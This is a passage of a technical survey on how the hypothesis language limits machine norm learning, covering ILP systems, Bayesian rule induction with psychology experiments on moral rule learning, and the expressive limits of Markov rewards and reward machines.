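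The first repair failed for lack of examples. The language could already express the correct rules, and a fuller use case was enough to select them. If the language had no `isVIP`, better examples would not make the correct rules learnable. By default, Corapi and colleagues declare every fixed relation in the program as a permitted condition, so `isVIP` would be missing only if a designer left it out on purpose or never recorded who the VIPs were. They don't discuss this case, but its consequences follow from their rules.

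The learner may still be able to satisfy the use case. If the declarations let a rule introduce a second member, it could keep the original rule 4, correct rule 5, add the misuse rule and also add this one:

```
initiated(perm(myDownload(X,B)),I) :-
    occurred(myDownload(Y,B),I).
```

Under this rule, whenever someone downloads a block, everyone gains permission to download the same block. Bob downloads x1 at time 3, so Charlie may download it at time 4. Nobody has downloaded x4 before time 6, so Alice's download is still a violation. The rule gives every expected outcome, but it is the wrong norm because, as with urgency and consent, it relies on a stand-in that happens to fit the examples. It lets ordinary members take popular blocks without sharing, and a VIP who is the first to download a rare block may commit a violation.

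Suppose the designer adds a second use case with the same events, except that Dave, an ordinary member, takes Charlie's place. In this case, the download at time 4 should be a violation. No set of rules can satisfy both use cases, because without `isVIP` the conditions can refer only to events and blocks, and these are the same for Charlie and Dave. If the declarations allowed rules to name individual members, the learner could exempt Charlie, but the exemption wouldn't cover other VIPs.

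At this point the learner returns no solution. Because the search is complete, this means that the language contains no solution within the permitted number of new rules. Corapi and colleagues also state a guarantee that the revision converges on the expected rules if it is given every possible use case and the language contains those rules. They describe this as an ideal case. Without `isVIP`, the language does not contain the correct norm, so no number of use cases leads to it.

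They write that the choice of declarations "is crucial and is ultimately the responsibility of the designer". More declarations cover more possible norms but slow the search, and fewer may produce only a partial solution. Designers have good reason to keep the language small. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that finding norms that fit labelled records of behaviour and minimally revising existing norms are both NP-complete.

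### Restrictions on the form of a rule

Mode declarations mainly control which predicates a rule may use. Metarules control its shape. A hospital might want this norm:

```
may_read(A,B) :- treats(A,B), on_duty(A).
```

To learn that someone may read a patient's record if they treat the patient and are on duty, a metarule system needs the template `P(A,B) :- Q(A,B), R(A)`, where P, Q and R stand for any predicates. If it has only `P(A,B) :- Q(A,B)`, it can learn a rule that lets everyone who treats a patient read the record, but it can't add the requirement to be on duty, even with `on_duty` in its vocabulary.

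Designers can accidentally remove a template, or metarule, that the learner needs. In *Logical reduction of metarules*, Cropper and Tourret (2019) studied ways to speed up learning by removing redundant metarules. A standard redundancy test removes a metarule with two conditions if another has only the first condition, because the longer one follows logically from the shorter. In their example, the system can then no longer learn fatherhood, which needs both `parent` and `male`. Cropper and Tourret propose removing a metarule only if the system can build it by chaining others together. This keeps the longer metarule, and in their experiments it generally made learning faster and more accurate than the standard tests did.

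Templates are also a poor tool for deliberately withholding a concept. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) describes a system whose templates fix only how many new variables a rule may introduce and whether it may use invented predicates. Any predicate in the background knowledge can appear in a rule, so a designer who wanted to exclude `isVIP` would have to delete the `isVIP` records from the background knowledge.

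A ban on negation would remove the VIP exception, just as it removed the consent norm. Even a technical setting for negation can change the norm. *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (2026), a guide to a recent ILP system, gives an example in which the learned rule is that an animal flies if it can't be shown to be flightless. When a setting requires at least one declared condition without `not`, the learner adds the condition that the animal is winged. The two rules give different answers for any wingless animal that nobody has recorded as flightless.

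Some norms require negation in two places. Suppose a newspaper may publish a photo only if everyone in it has agreed. Logic programs of this kind have no direct way to say "everyone", but they can say that there is nobody who hasn't agreed:

```
may_publish(P) :- photo(P), not inv1(P).
inv1(P) :- shows(P,X), not agreed(X,P).
```

The designer didn't supply the predicate `inv1`, which means "someone in the photo hasn't agreed", so the learner has to invent it and then negate it. *Generalisation Through Negation and Predicate Invention* (Cerna and Cropper, 2023) introduces NOPI, a system that does this, and compares it with Popper on 23 tasks. Both systems could negate the predicates they were given, but only NOPI could negate invented ones. NOPI scored 100% on 22 of the tasks and 92% on the other.

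Popper failed in two ways. On some tasks it proved in under a second that no rules in its language fitted the examples. On the task "all the pieces are red", it returned four rules about which pieces touched and how they were oriented, and these were right on 55% of test cases. A designer would notice the first kind of failure immediately, but might discover the second only by testing the rules on new cases. NOPI, which has the richer language, did worse than Popper on tasks that didn't need it. Cerna and Cropper attribute this to the larger hypothesis space.

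Predicate invention lets a learner extend its own vocabulary, but it wouldn't recover `isVIP`. The learner has to define an invented predicate using the predicates it already has. If none of those distinguishes Charlie from Dave, no definition built from them will either. Someone has to add new information, as the ethicist does when GenEth needs another feature.

### Three conditions for a chatbot

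Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, applied ILP to a customer-service chatbot. A trainer enters sample answers and marks each one as unethical or not, and the learner revises its rules after each case. The rules can use three conditions: the answer lacks supporting evidence, spreads a false belief, or exploits the customer's emotions.

In the first case, an answer calls a product a healthy way to lose weight but gives no evidence. The learner has not yet seen an acceptable answer, so it learns a rule that classifies every answer as unethical. The second case is an acceptable answer backed by evidence, so the learner narrows the rule to answers that lack evidence. The third answer, "Without our product you become fat", exploits emotions and spreads a false belief. The fourth exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer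 marks it as acceptable. The rules now forbid answers that lack evidence and answers that spread false beliefs.

Three yes-or-no conditions allow 256 possible norms, but a set of rules here can express only 20 of them because the declarations include no negated conditions. In all 20, adding a fault never makes an unethical answer acceptable. Lower bounds give GenEth the same kind of guarantee.

The same vocabulary excludes norms that the company would want. Dyoub and colleagues list confidentiality among the usual codes of customer service, but an answer that reveals another customer's address can be true, well supported and unemotional. The learner could forbid it only by forbidding every answer. They also accept appealing to customers' emotions but consider it unethical to manipulate customers by evoking fear or sadness. The language has one predicate for both. After the fourth case, the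 learner can't forbid frightening a customer with a true and well-supported claim, because that answer has the same description as the one the trainer accepted. The experiment illustrates the method, but it was preliminary and used few examples, so it doesn't show how well the method works in real conversations.

### Vocabularies written by language models

A person chose the predicates in these examples, but Yang and colleagues had language models choose them. Another model then uses those predicates to translate each text into facts. MAXSYNTH, an ILP solver, learns the rules from these facts by minimising the size of the program plus the number of training examples the program gets wrong.

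They compared the pipeline, which restricts the hypothesis language, to a method in which a language model writes its hypotheses directly, including as program code. The restriction lowered accuracy on a simple task, deciding which shoes suit a business occasion, where the pipeline scored about 88% and the direct method scored 95% to 98% for the three models that produced results. It raised accuracy on Zendo, a harder task about relations between several objects, where the pipeline scored 77% to 81% and the direct method 47% to 60%.

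MAXSYNTH's scoring means it may miss rare exceptions to norms. An extra condition makes the program one unit longer, so it improves the score only if it corrects at least two training examples. In the file-sharing use case, the VIP exception changes the verdict on a single download, so the rule that includes it would score no better than the rule without it. Corapi and colleagues' learner must satisfy every expected outcome, so it keeps the exception, but it would also keep a mistaken one.

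Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, had a language model turn short stories into facts and help generate the mode declarations. In general, the predicate in a question becomes a possible conclusion, and those in the story's statements become possible conditions. An ILP system then learned rules to answer the questions. It solved 15 of 20 standard tasks with perfect accuracy and no human help. Two more needed manual changes, such as adding a ready-made rule for counting. The other three remained unsolved, and in two of these the learner needed ideas that the stories never state, such as that someone who receives a gift then possesses it. A vocabulary drawn from what people write down will tend to omit what they take for granted, and many norms rest on such assumptions.

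Yu and colleagues make a similar criticism of Yang and colleagues' predicates, which they say capture only patterns stated explicitly in the descriptions. Yu and colleagues' system uses a language model to invent predicates for unstated patterns, then tests each predicate on the examples. When the target was a pair in poker, the model first proposed a predicate for cards of the same suit. After the test showed that negative examples satisfied it too, the model found the repeated rank. The system's success rate was 80% with this test, 73% when the model critiqued its own proposals instead, and 58% without any checking.

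The definition of a repeated rank has to state that the two cards are different, and the ILP system couldn't introduce that condition itself. A language model can add operations such as inequality and arithmetic to the hypothesis language, as well as name combinations of existing predicates, but it can't supply a missing fact about who is a VIP.

Using a language model to propose the rules themselves has another drawback. Benterki and colleagues, who take this approach, point out that their system has no completeness guarantee. It solved all 30 of its test tasks, even when meaningless labels replaced the predicates' names, though it then needed more attempts. But if it failed on the use cases with Charlie and Dave, the designer wouldn't know whether the vocabulary lacked a predicate or the model had missed a rule that the vocabulary could express.

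## Norms inferred from a fixed list of candidate rules

ILP systems build rules out of predicates. A Bayesian learner can instead start with a list of complete norms and give each one a probability, which rises or falls with the evidence. Psychologists have used very short lists to model how people learn a rule from a few examples, and computer scientists have given a longer list to simulated agents. In both cases the probabilities come from Bayes' rule:

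$$p(h \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h' \in H} p(D \mid h')\,p(h')}$$

Here *p*(*h*) is the prior, the probability of norm *h* before the learner sees any evidence. The likelihood, *p*(*D*|*h*), is the probability of the evidence *D* if *h* is in force, and the sum runs over every norm in the list *H*. A norm that isn't on the list has no term in the formula, so no evidence can make the learner believe it.

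### The size principle

Lopez (2018), in *Learning Moral Rules*, suggests that adults may scold a child more for taking another child's cookie than for refusing to share one. The child could infer a narrow rule against upsetting people through action, or a broad rule that also forbids upsetting them through inaction. Every violation of the narrow rule also violates the broad one, so a scolding for taking cookies fits both. In the earlier ILP examples, a case with the opposite verdict could distinguish between such rules, but adults seldom list what a rule allows.

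The size principle breaks the tie without such a case. Call the set of all acts that violate a rule its extension. If the examples are random draws from the extension, each has probability 1/size(*h*), and *n* of them together have probability

$$p(D \mid h) = \left[\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right]^n$$

If *n* examples fit both rules, they favor the narrower rule by the ratio of the broader rule's size to the narrower rule's size, raised to the power *n*. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020) illustrate this with dice in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*. The rolls 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1 could come from a four-sided die or a ten-sided one, but they are (10/4)⁸, or about 1,500, times as probable with the four-sided die.

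Suppose a nursery offers 20 equally common ways to upset another child, ten by deeds and ten by omissions. One scolding for a deed favors the narrow rule by 2 to 1, and four favor it by 16 to 1. A child who at first thought the broad rule four times as likely as the narrow one would think the narrow rule four times as likely after four such scoldings. But a single scolding for an omission would eliminate the narrow rule, because that example has a probability of zero under it.

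This works somewhat like a preference bias, but it comes from the likelihood rather than a ranking fixed in advance, so it gets stronger with every example. It also doesn't depend on how long a rule is, since a narrower rule can be longer, as "don't upset people by what you do" is compared with "don't upset people".

The size principle depends on how the examples arise. If a parent comments on whatever the child happens to do next, both rules predict the same verdict on every deed, so seeing more deeds doesn't help the learner choose between them. A learner that applied the size principle to such cases would become much too confident in the narrow rule.

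### What people infer from a few violations

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argued that the size principle explains how children could come to interpret rules more narrowly than a utilitarian would, even from limited and ambiguous evidence. They showed people sample violations of an unfamiliar rule and then asked about new cases. According to the summary in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), when the sample violations involved only people causing an outcome, participants applied the rule to others who caused one but not to people who failed to prevent one. They extended it to such failures only if the samples included some.

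Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that one sample violation was enough to produce the narrow reading. The size principle probably can't explain this alone, because one example favors the narrow rule only by the ratio of the two sizes, which is 2 to 1 in the nursery. Participants seem to have expected a rule about acts from the start.

Ayars and Nichols propose that people learn this expectation rather than being born with it. On their account, most rules people meet concern acts, so people form an overhypothesis, a general belief about what rules are like. In one experiment, participants first learned either three rules against producing an outcome or three that also forbade allowing it. The second group was more likely to think a further rule forbade allowing an outcome. In another experiment, learning three of the broader rules had more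 effect than learning one. In a third, people who had seen laws that punish accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents too. These results show that experience can change the expectation, but not that experience created it, since an innate expectation could shift in the same way.

Later experiments tested the size principle more directly by varying group sizes. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) told 480 adults about an island with two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. A video picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and labelled each as breaking a rule. Participants then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too. The researchers varied the share of the island's population that belonged to the violators' group.

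Their model has two hypotheses, that the rule covers only this group or that it covers everyone. If the group makes up 20% of the island, four examples favor the narrow rule by 5⁴ = 625 to 1. The table compares what the adults did with the model's predictions for a learner that starts with no preference. The last column gives the prior odds in favor of the broad rule that would make the model match the adults.

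| Violators' group, as share of island | Predicted to extend the rule to the other group | Did extend it | Prior odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | about 240 to 1 |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | about 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | about 2 to 1 |

The adults' answers moved in the predicted direction, and Partington and colleagues conclude that people combine the size principle with a bias towards inclusive rules. But no single prior fits all three rows. People responded to group size much less than the formula predicts. Perhaps they treated the four islanders as fewer than four independent pieces of evidence, or different participants had very different priors, which would make the average response less sensitive to group size. The experiment is good evidence that people consider the size of the group the examples come from, but weaker evidence for the formula's exponent.

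A second study tested 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds limited the rule to the sampled group in 33% of usable trials when that group was small and in 18% when it was large. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone in both conditions, although the rules children stated in their own words varied with group size.

The two-item list matters as much as the formula. In the 20% condition, seven members of the small group wore ribbons. If the list had included the rule that only the four highlighted individuals may not wear one, the size principle would favor it over the rule for the whole group by (7/4)⁴, or about 9 to 1, and the learner would not generalise the rule to anyone else. Partington and colleagues note this problem, which a learner can avoid by leaving such rules off the list or giving them a low prior. Of the 198 interpretable rules children stated, ten were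 of this kind, applying only to certain members of a group, and another four forbade one group to wear the clothing and required the other to wear it. A learner restricted to the model's list couldn't have produced any of these 14 rules.

### Where the candidates come from

The legal scholar John Mikhail gives a different explanation of how people come to draw fine moral distinctions. Phelan's review of Mikhail's 2011 book, *Elements of Moral Cognition*, says the book's central analogy compares moral thinking to Noam Chomsky's account of language, a comparison that goes back to the philosopher John Rawls. Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech to work out grammar unless they are born with part of it, and Mikhail argues the same about morality.

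The main evidence for an innate moral faculty comes from trolley cases. Most people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one, but may not push someone off a footbridge to stop it. Lopez explains that these judgments follow the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a means is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. To apply the doctrine, a person has to distinguish ends, means and side effects and recognise a wrong such as battery. Mikhail considers it implausible that children learn all this from instruction, and concludes that humans have an innate faculty for acquiring a moral grammar.

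In *Rational Rules* (2021), Nichols replies that children have enough evidence. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains how the size principle extends to double effect. The harms that people intend are a subset of the harms that they foresee, so examples of intended harm alone favor the narrower rule. Nichols also offers a learned version of a principle that Mikhail treats as part of the innate grammar, that whatever no rule forbids is permitted. (ILP programs get a similar default from the closed-world assumption.)

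Nativists object that this explains only how a child chooses between candidates. The child must already have the concepts of agent, intention, cause and wrong, and be considering the right candidates. They add that the rules in the experiments are much simpler than those children eventually learn, which include exceptions for self-defence and duress and a prohibition on unreasonable risks. Showing that statistical learning could in principle produce a rule also doesn't refute the claim that it is unlikely to have done so.

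Nichols concedes that the theory takes the concepts for granted. Lopez, who worked on the 2016 experiments, gives the most useful reply. She accepts that children probably have innate social and normative capacities but denies that these are specific to morality. A child needs the concepts of intention and cause to understand why someone is reaching for a cup, and can then use them in moral rules. This accounts for some of the vocabulary, but not for why a child would compare the particular two rules that psychologists put in their models out of the enormous number the vocabulary can express. Ayars and Nichols's overhypotheses help explain how a child ranks the candidate rules, but not how the child comes to have them. Both sides therefore need a restricted hypothesis space but disagree about whether any of the restriction is specific to morality.

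A learner can also have the right norm on its list and reject it, because the evidence comes from a community with a different norm. *Learning social rules* gives the example of a law that lets men vote but not women. Someone who learns from examples would correctly infer that the rule covers only men. They would need to ask what voting rights are for to see that the restriction is arbitrary. May makes a similar point about the rapid change in American attitudes to gay people. Many people seem to have noticed that they accepted a daughter's relationship while rejecting others like it, which is different from seeing new examples of violations.

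### Sixty-eight candidates for a simulated community

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) gave simulated agents a much longer list. The agents collect apples on a grid for reward. Apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty. Agents can clean the river and pay one another in apples. Each has its own territory and a visible role as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

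Norms are rules in first-order logic, which can refer to objects and their properties. A prohibition consists of an action and a condition that must not hold in the resulting state. An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline. (A later section covers norms that depend on longer sequences of events.) These are two of the norms:

```
% don't move to a cell that has apples and is on someone else's land
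Prohibition: Move(m,c),  Apl(c) and Foreign(c)

% a cleaner must clean the river within 20 steps once it is over 30% dirty
Obligation:  Dirt(r) > 0.3 and Look(m) = C,  Cleaned(m,r),  20
```

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated the list by combining such predicates with a range of numerical thresholds, using at most three parameters in each norm:

| Candidate norms | Number |
|---|---|
| Don't enter a cell, depending on its apples, its owner and the number of apples nearby | 20 |
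| Don't move at all when the river is more than 30%, 35%, … 60% dirty | 7 |
| Don't move at all while facing north, east, south or west | 4 |
| Clean the river when it is more than 30%, 35%, … 60% dirty, if you have a given role | 21 |
| Pay someone after 10, 15, … 30 steps without paying, if you have a given role | 15 |
| Punish any agent that violates a norm | 1 |

In the main experiment, three experienced agents follow up to five of these norms while a fourth agent, the learner, watches them for 300 steps. The learner first gives each candidate a 5% probability. For every candidate, it works out how an agent would plan if that norm were in force, and therefore how probable each observed action would be. Actions that comply with the norm raise its probability, and violations lower it. The learner accepts a norm and begins to obey it when its probability reaches 95%.

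The Bayesian learner learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that earlier methods without explicit rules needed millions. Bayesian inference does not account for all of this difference, because the learner also had a fairly accurate model of its environment and of the other agents, and a list of 68 norms that contained every norm it had to learn.

Recall is the share of the norms in force that the learner accepted, and precision is the share of its accepted norms that were in force. With five norms in force, recall rose from 0.25 after 75 steps to 0.83 after 300, while precision fell from 0.47 to 0.32. The next table gives the figures at 300 steps for different numbers of norms. Its last two columns are rough estimates calculated from the averages.

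| Norms in force | Precision | Recall | Accepted correctly | Accepted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.6 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 1.6 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 3.3 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 4.2 | 9 |

A precision of 0.32 is well above the 0.07 that a learner would get by accepting norms at random. But the number of wrongly accepted norms hardly depends on how many norms the agents follow. Precision improves down the table mainly because more of the candidates are true. In a community with few norms, most of the norms the learner obeyed would be ones that nobody else follows.

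### Why the learner accepts too many norms

One reason is the difference in evidence. The islanders in the psychology experiments broke a rule, and examples of violations favor the rule that forbids the least. The simulated learner mostly sees ordinary behavior, which favors norms that forbid more. Suppose an agent has ten equally attractive moves and a candidate norm forbids five of them. An agent that obeys the norm chooses among the other five, so each compliant move is twice as probable if the norm exists. The size principle applies here to the set of permitted actions instead of the set of violations.

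A candidate rule needs evidence that favors it by 361 to 1 to go from 5% to 95% probability. Nine moves that each favor it by 2 to 1 are enough, as are 592 moves that each favor it by 1.01 to 1. The learner watches three agents for 300 steps, or 900 moves, so even a weak regularity can make it confident in a rule if nothing contradicts that rule.

**Accidental regularities.** Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that the learner sometimes inferred a nonexistent norm against moving when the river is more than 55% dirty. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so it rarely got that dirty and the learner didn't see anyone break the supposed rule. A designer could prevent this mistake by removing the candidate from the list, since such a norm makes little sense. Better inference might also make the mistake less common, because the duty to clean already explains why the river stays clean.

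A duty to clean whenever the river is over 30% dirty implies a duty to clean whenever it is over 40% dirty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner often accepted both because it updates each norm separately, as if it were the only one that could be in force. This approximates an exact Bayesian learner, which would have to give a probability to every *set* of norms, and 68 candidates form about 3 × 10²⁰ sets.

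Suppose cleaners clean the river when it is over 40% dirty, and this behaviour is 400 times as probable under the 30% duty, the 40% duty or both as under neither. If the learner updates each duty separately, each reaches a probability of about 95.5%, so the learner accepts both. Exact inference over the four possible sets gives each duty about 50% and the set containing both less than 3%, because one duty is enough to explain the behaviour. If the cleaners then clean the river at 32%, and this evidence is just as strong, exact inference raises the 30% duty above 99% and returns the 40% duty to about 5%. Separate updates leave the 40% duty at 95.5%, because an observation at 32% has no bearing on it.

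These errors are often harmless. An agent that obeys the 30% duty for cleaners also obeys the six versions with higher thresholds. The prohibition on entering a foreign cell with apples implies eight narrower versions that apply only when few apples are nearby. At least 14 other candidates therefore follow from the five norms in force, and accepting any of them counts as a mistake when precision is calculated. The nine or so wrongly accepted norms may include many of these, so the precision of 0.32 probably makes the learner's behaviour look worse than it was. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan don't report these implied norms separately from other errors.

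The learner's average confidence in the farmer's duty to pay was only 0.4 after 300 steps. To pay, the farmer had to run after the cleaner, and it often failed. The learner took these failures as evidence that there was no such duty, because its model of behaviour didn't distinguish an agent that tries and fails from one that has no obligation. The norm was on the list of candidates, and the approximation didn't cause the error.

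Obligations were also hard to pass on. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced each agent after a fixed lifespan, so that newcomers had to learn from those already there. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations tended to disappear even with lifespans of 600. A newcomer could learn a role's duties only from the other agent in that role. In this experiment the agents also chose again every ten steps which uncertain norms to follow, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through, which gave newcomers even less to learn from.

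### When the right norm is not on the list

All five norms were on the learner's list, so none of the errors above comes from a missing norm. But the list does exclude some plausible norms. The 15 payment norms depend only on the payer's role and the time since the last payment, not on whether anyone has cleaned the river, so the learner couldn't acquire the norm that farmers pay for cleaning that someone has done. If cleaners usually work at regular intervals, a time-based norm would fit almost as well, and the learner would keep paying a cleaner who had stopped working.

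The list also can't express exceptions by invitation. Suppose agents may pick apples on someone else's land if the owner has invited them. The learner would count every invited guest who does so as violating the property norm. If there were many such guests, it would conclude that the community has no such norm, and if there were few, it might infer an absolute ban. It wouldn't report a problem in either case, because it always gives each candidate a probability, and low probabilities for all of them are also what it would produce for a community without norms. Corapi and colleagues' system, by contrast, returns no solution when its language can't fit the use cases.

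The list also determines which norms can arise when there is nobody to learn from. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no experienced agents. Each tried out norms it was unsure of, the others took this as evidence for those norms, and the group converged on shared norms, many of which had no use. Among the most common were bans on moving when the river was more than 55% or 60% dirty, and on moving while facing east. The ban on moving while facing east could emerge only because the procedure that generated the list had combined "facing east" with "don't move".

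Deleting the 11 candidates that stop an agent from moving at all would rule out these outcomes with almost no loss, since a community is unlikely to need those rules. Removing some of the thresholds is riskier. With only the 30% candidate left for cleaners, the learner could no longer accept seven versions of the same duty. But if it joined a community that cleans the river at 45%, it would count a violation when cleaners ignored a river that was 40% dirty, and it might decide that they had no duty to clean at all.

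## Norms about sequences of events: reward machines

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's list had no norm that let an agent pick apples on someone else's land after an invitation. In many everyday norms, an earlier event likewise decides whether a later one is permitted, as in "ask before you take". Taking looks the same whether or not anyone asked first, so a learner can acquire this norm only if its hypothesis language can refer to the past.

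The standard hypothesis language in reinforcement learning can't express norms about sequences of events. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, and the reward at each step usually depends only on the present state and action. Researchers call this a Markov reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

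### What a reward without memory excludes

Suppose a kitchen robot has two moves, and in each it can ask, take or wait. The state records only where the robot is standing, which doesn't change. The whole reward function is then three numbers, *a* for asking, *t* for taking and *w* for waiting. The designer wants two things:

- Asking and then taking should beat asking and then waiting, so *a* + γ*t* > *a* + γ*w*, which means *t* > *w*.
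- Waiting and then taking should be worse than waiting twice, so *w* + γ*t* < *w* + γ*w*, which means *t* < *w*.

No three numbers satisfy both conditions. A bigger reward for asking doesn't help, because *a* cancels out of the first condition and doesn't appear in the second. A learner restricted to this language will end up either permitting or discouraging taking in all cases, depending on which cases are more common in its examples. If the state also records whether the robot has asked, taking can have a different reward in each case and the conflict disappears.

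*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that the problem is general. A designer might specify a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions (as in the kitchen). Each kind of specification includes cases that no Markov reward can express. One example from the paper is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

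Two states are enough to show why. Say a hospital robot shuttles between two corridors. It may keep left in both or right in both, but it must not mix. (Abel and colleagues' own two-state example requires a different action in each state, which is the same problem with the labels swapped in one state.) Let *L*₁ and *R*₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and *L*₂ and *R*₂ those in the second. Up to a common factor, the four policies have these values:

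| First corridor, second corridor | Value | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | *L*₁ + γ*L*₂ | permitted |
| right, right | *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ | permitted |
| left, right | *L*₁ + γ*R*₂ | forbidden |
| right, left | *R*₁ + γ*L*₂ | forbidden |

The two permitted values have the same sum as the two forbidden ones, so the permitted values can't both be higher than both forbidden ones. If the learner sets the reward to 1 for left and 0 for right, it has learned "keep left". This is stricter than the correct norm, and under it a robot that always keeps right scores lower than one that mixes left and right.

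Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Such a report would give a designer the same kind of warning as Corapi and colleagues' learner. But the algorithm needs a full model of the environment and a complete statement of what is acceptable.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, identify three broader groups of norms that Markov rewards exclude, apart from trivial cases:

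- **Priorities and thresholds.** A Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. It can't give one duty absolute priority over another, or pursue speed only once safety has reached a set level.
- **Caution.** People often prefer a certain gain to a gamble with a higher average. Economists model this by giving each extra unit of a large total less value. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reshape another's totals in this way, provided γ is at least 0.5.
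- **Keeping options open.** "You should always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do, not what it does. In one known environment, a designer could list the places with no way back and penalise them, but no single reward function expresses the norm in every environment.

In these results, a reward succeeds only if it ranks all policies correctly. If the designer only needs one policy to rank highest, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward is enough. Skalse and Abate use the stricter definition because training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect ones matters. They add that most algorithms for learning rewards assume a Markov reward, so the algorithms' hypothesis spaces are often misspecified.

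One response is to take norms out of the reward. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) leaves the agent's mission in the reward and states its obligations and permissions separately in a logic. Another response is to give the reward a memory. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel and colleagues' limits apply to rewards that use the same states as the environment, and that a designer can add states.

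### A machine for "ask before you take"

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that assigns reward according to the sequence of events so far. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states *U*, a set of events *P*, rules for moving between states and for the reward on each move, and an initial, an accepting and a rejecting state. The accepting state marks success, and the rejecting state marks a failure that the agent can't undo. A separate labelling function identifies which events occur at each step, and its errors lead to incorrect machines.

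For "ask before you take", the machine needs four states. "Not asked" is the initial state, "complied" is the accepting state and "violated" is the rejecting state:

| Current state | Events at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| not asked | `ask and not take` | asked | 0 |
| not asked | `take` | violated | 0 |
| asked | `take` | complied | 1 |

In every other case the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. If the robot asks at step 2 and takes at step 4, the machine moves to "asked" at step 2, stays there during step 3, and reaches "complied" at step 4. If the robot takes first, the machine moves to "violated", and asking afterwards makes no difference. The robot's policy receives both the machine's state and the robot's position. The reward is Markov again with respect to this pair, so ordinary training methods work.

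The corridor norm is just as easy to write, with one state for a robot that started on the left and another for one that started on the right. But memory doesn't help with every norm on Skalse and Abate's list. The events record only what happened, so the machine can't detect whether the robot could still have returned to the start unless someone defines an event for losing the ability to return.

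The vocabulary of events limits the machine in the same way that predicates limit an ILP system. This machine has an event for asking but none for the owner's answer. It therefore lets the robot take the cup even after the owner has refused, and rearranging the states cannot fix this.

A neural network with its own memory can fail to work out the machine's state from reward alone. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, hid finite machines from agents and rewarded them only if the machine ended in an accepting state. A simple classifier then tried to read the machine's state from the network's internal activity. It failed on 86 of 103 machines in which no event sends two different states to the same next state, such as one that tracks whether a count is odd or even. The network had enough capacity, since the same kind of network tracked the state perfectly on Allchin's main tasks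 when trained directly to predict it. "Ask before you take" should be easier to learn, because asking leads to "asked" from either of the first two states, but agents sometimes failed on machines with this kind of merging too.

### Learning a machine from traces

*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) uses ILASP, the ILP system with the switch that bars negated conditions, to learn such machines. Each example is a trace, which lists the events in one of the agent's attempts. A goal trace ends in success, a dead-end trace in failure, and an incomplete trace in neither. The learner looks for a machine with as few states as possible that classifies every trace correctly, and it learns a new machine only when the current one gets a trace wrong.

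For "ask before you take", learning might go like this:

| New trace | Type | Machine that the learner could adopt |
|---|---|---|
| ask, take | goal | `take` leads to success |
| take | dead-end | `ask` leads to success, `take` leads to failure |
| ask | incomplete | the full machine, with the state "asked" |

The second machine fits the first two traces, although it rewards the robot merely for asking. The third trace shows that asking doesn't finish the task. The learner therefore adds a state, because without one the machine would have to stay in its initial state after the robot asks, and `take` would have to lead from that state to both success and failure.

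The number of states therefore acts as a preference bias, since the learner adds states only when no smaller machine fits. The list of events is a language bias. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that a finite number of such corrections is enough to find the correct machine, but only if it is in the hypothesis space. In their experiments, the environment already applies the norm by deciding whether each trace is a success, and the learner only recovers the norm's structure. To teach a robot a new norm this way, a person would have to judge the traces.

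The search gets harder quickly as machines grow. An edge (a possible move between states) starts from one of the |*U*| − 2 states that don't end the task and leads to one of the |*U*| − 1 other states. If the language allows up to *k* alternative edges between the same two states, then

$$\text{possible edges} = (|U|-2)(|U|-1)k$$

$$\text{possible conditions} = (|U|-2)(|U|-1)k \times 2|P|$$

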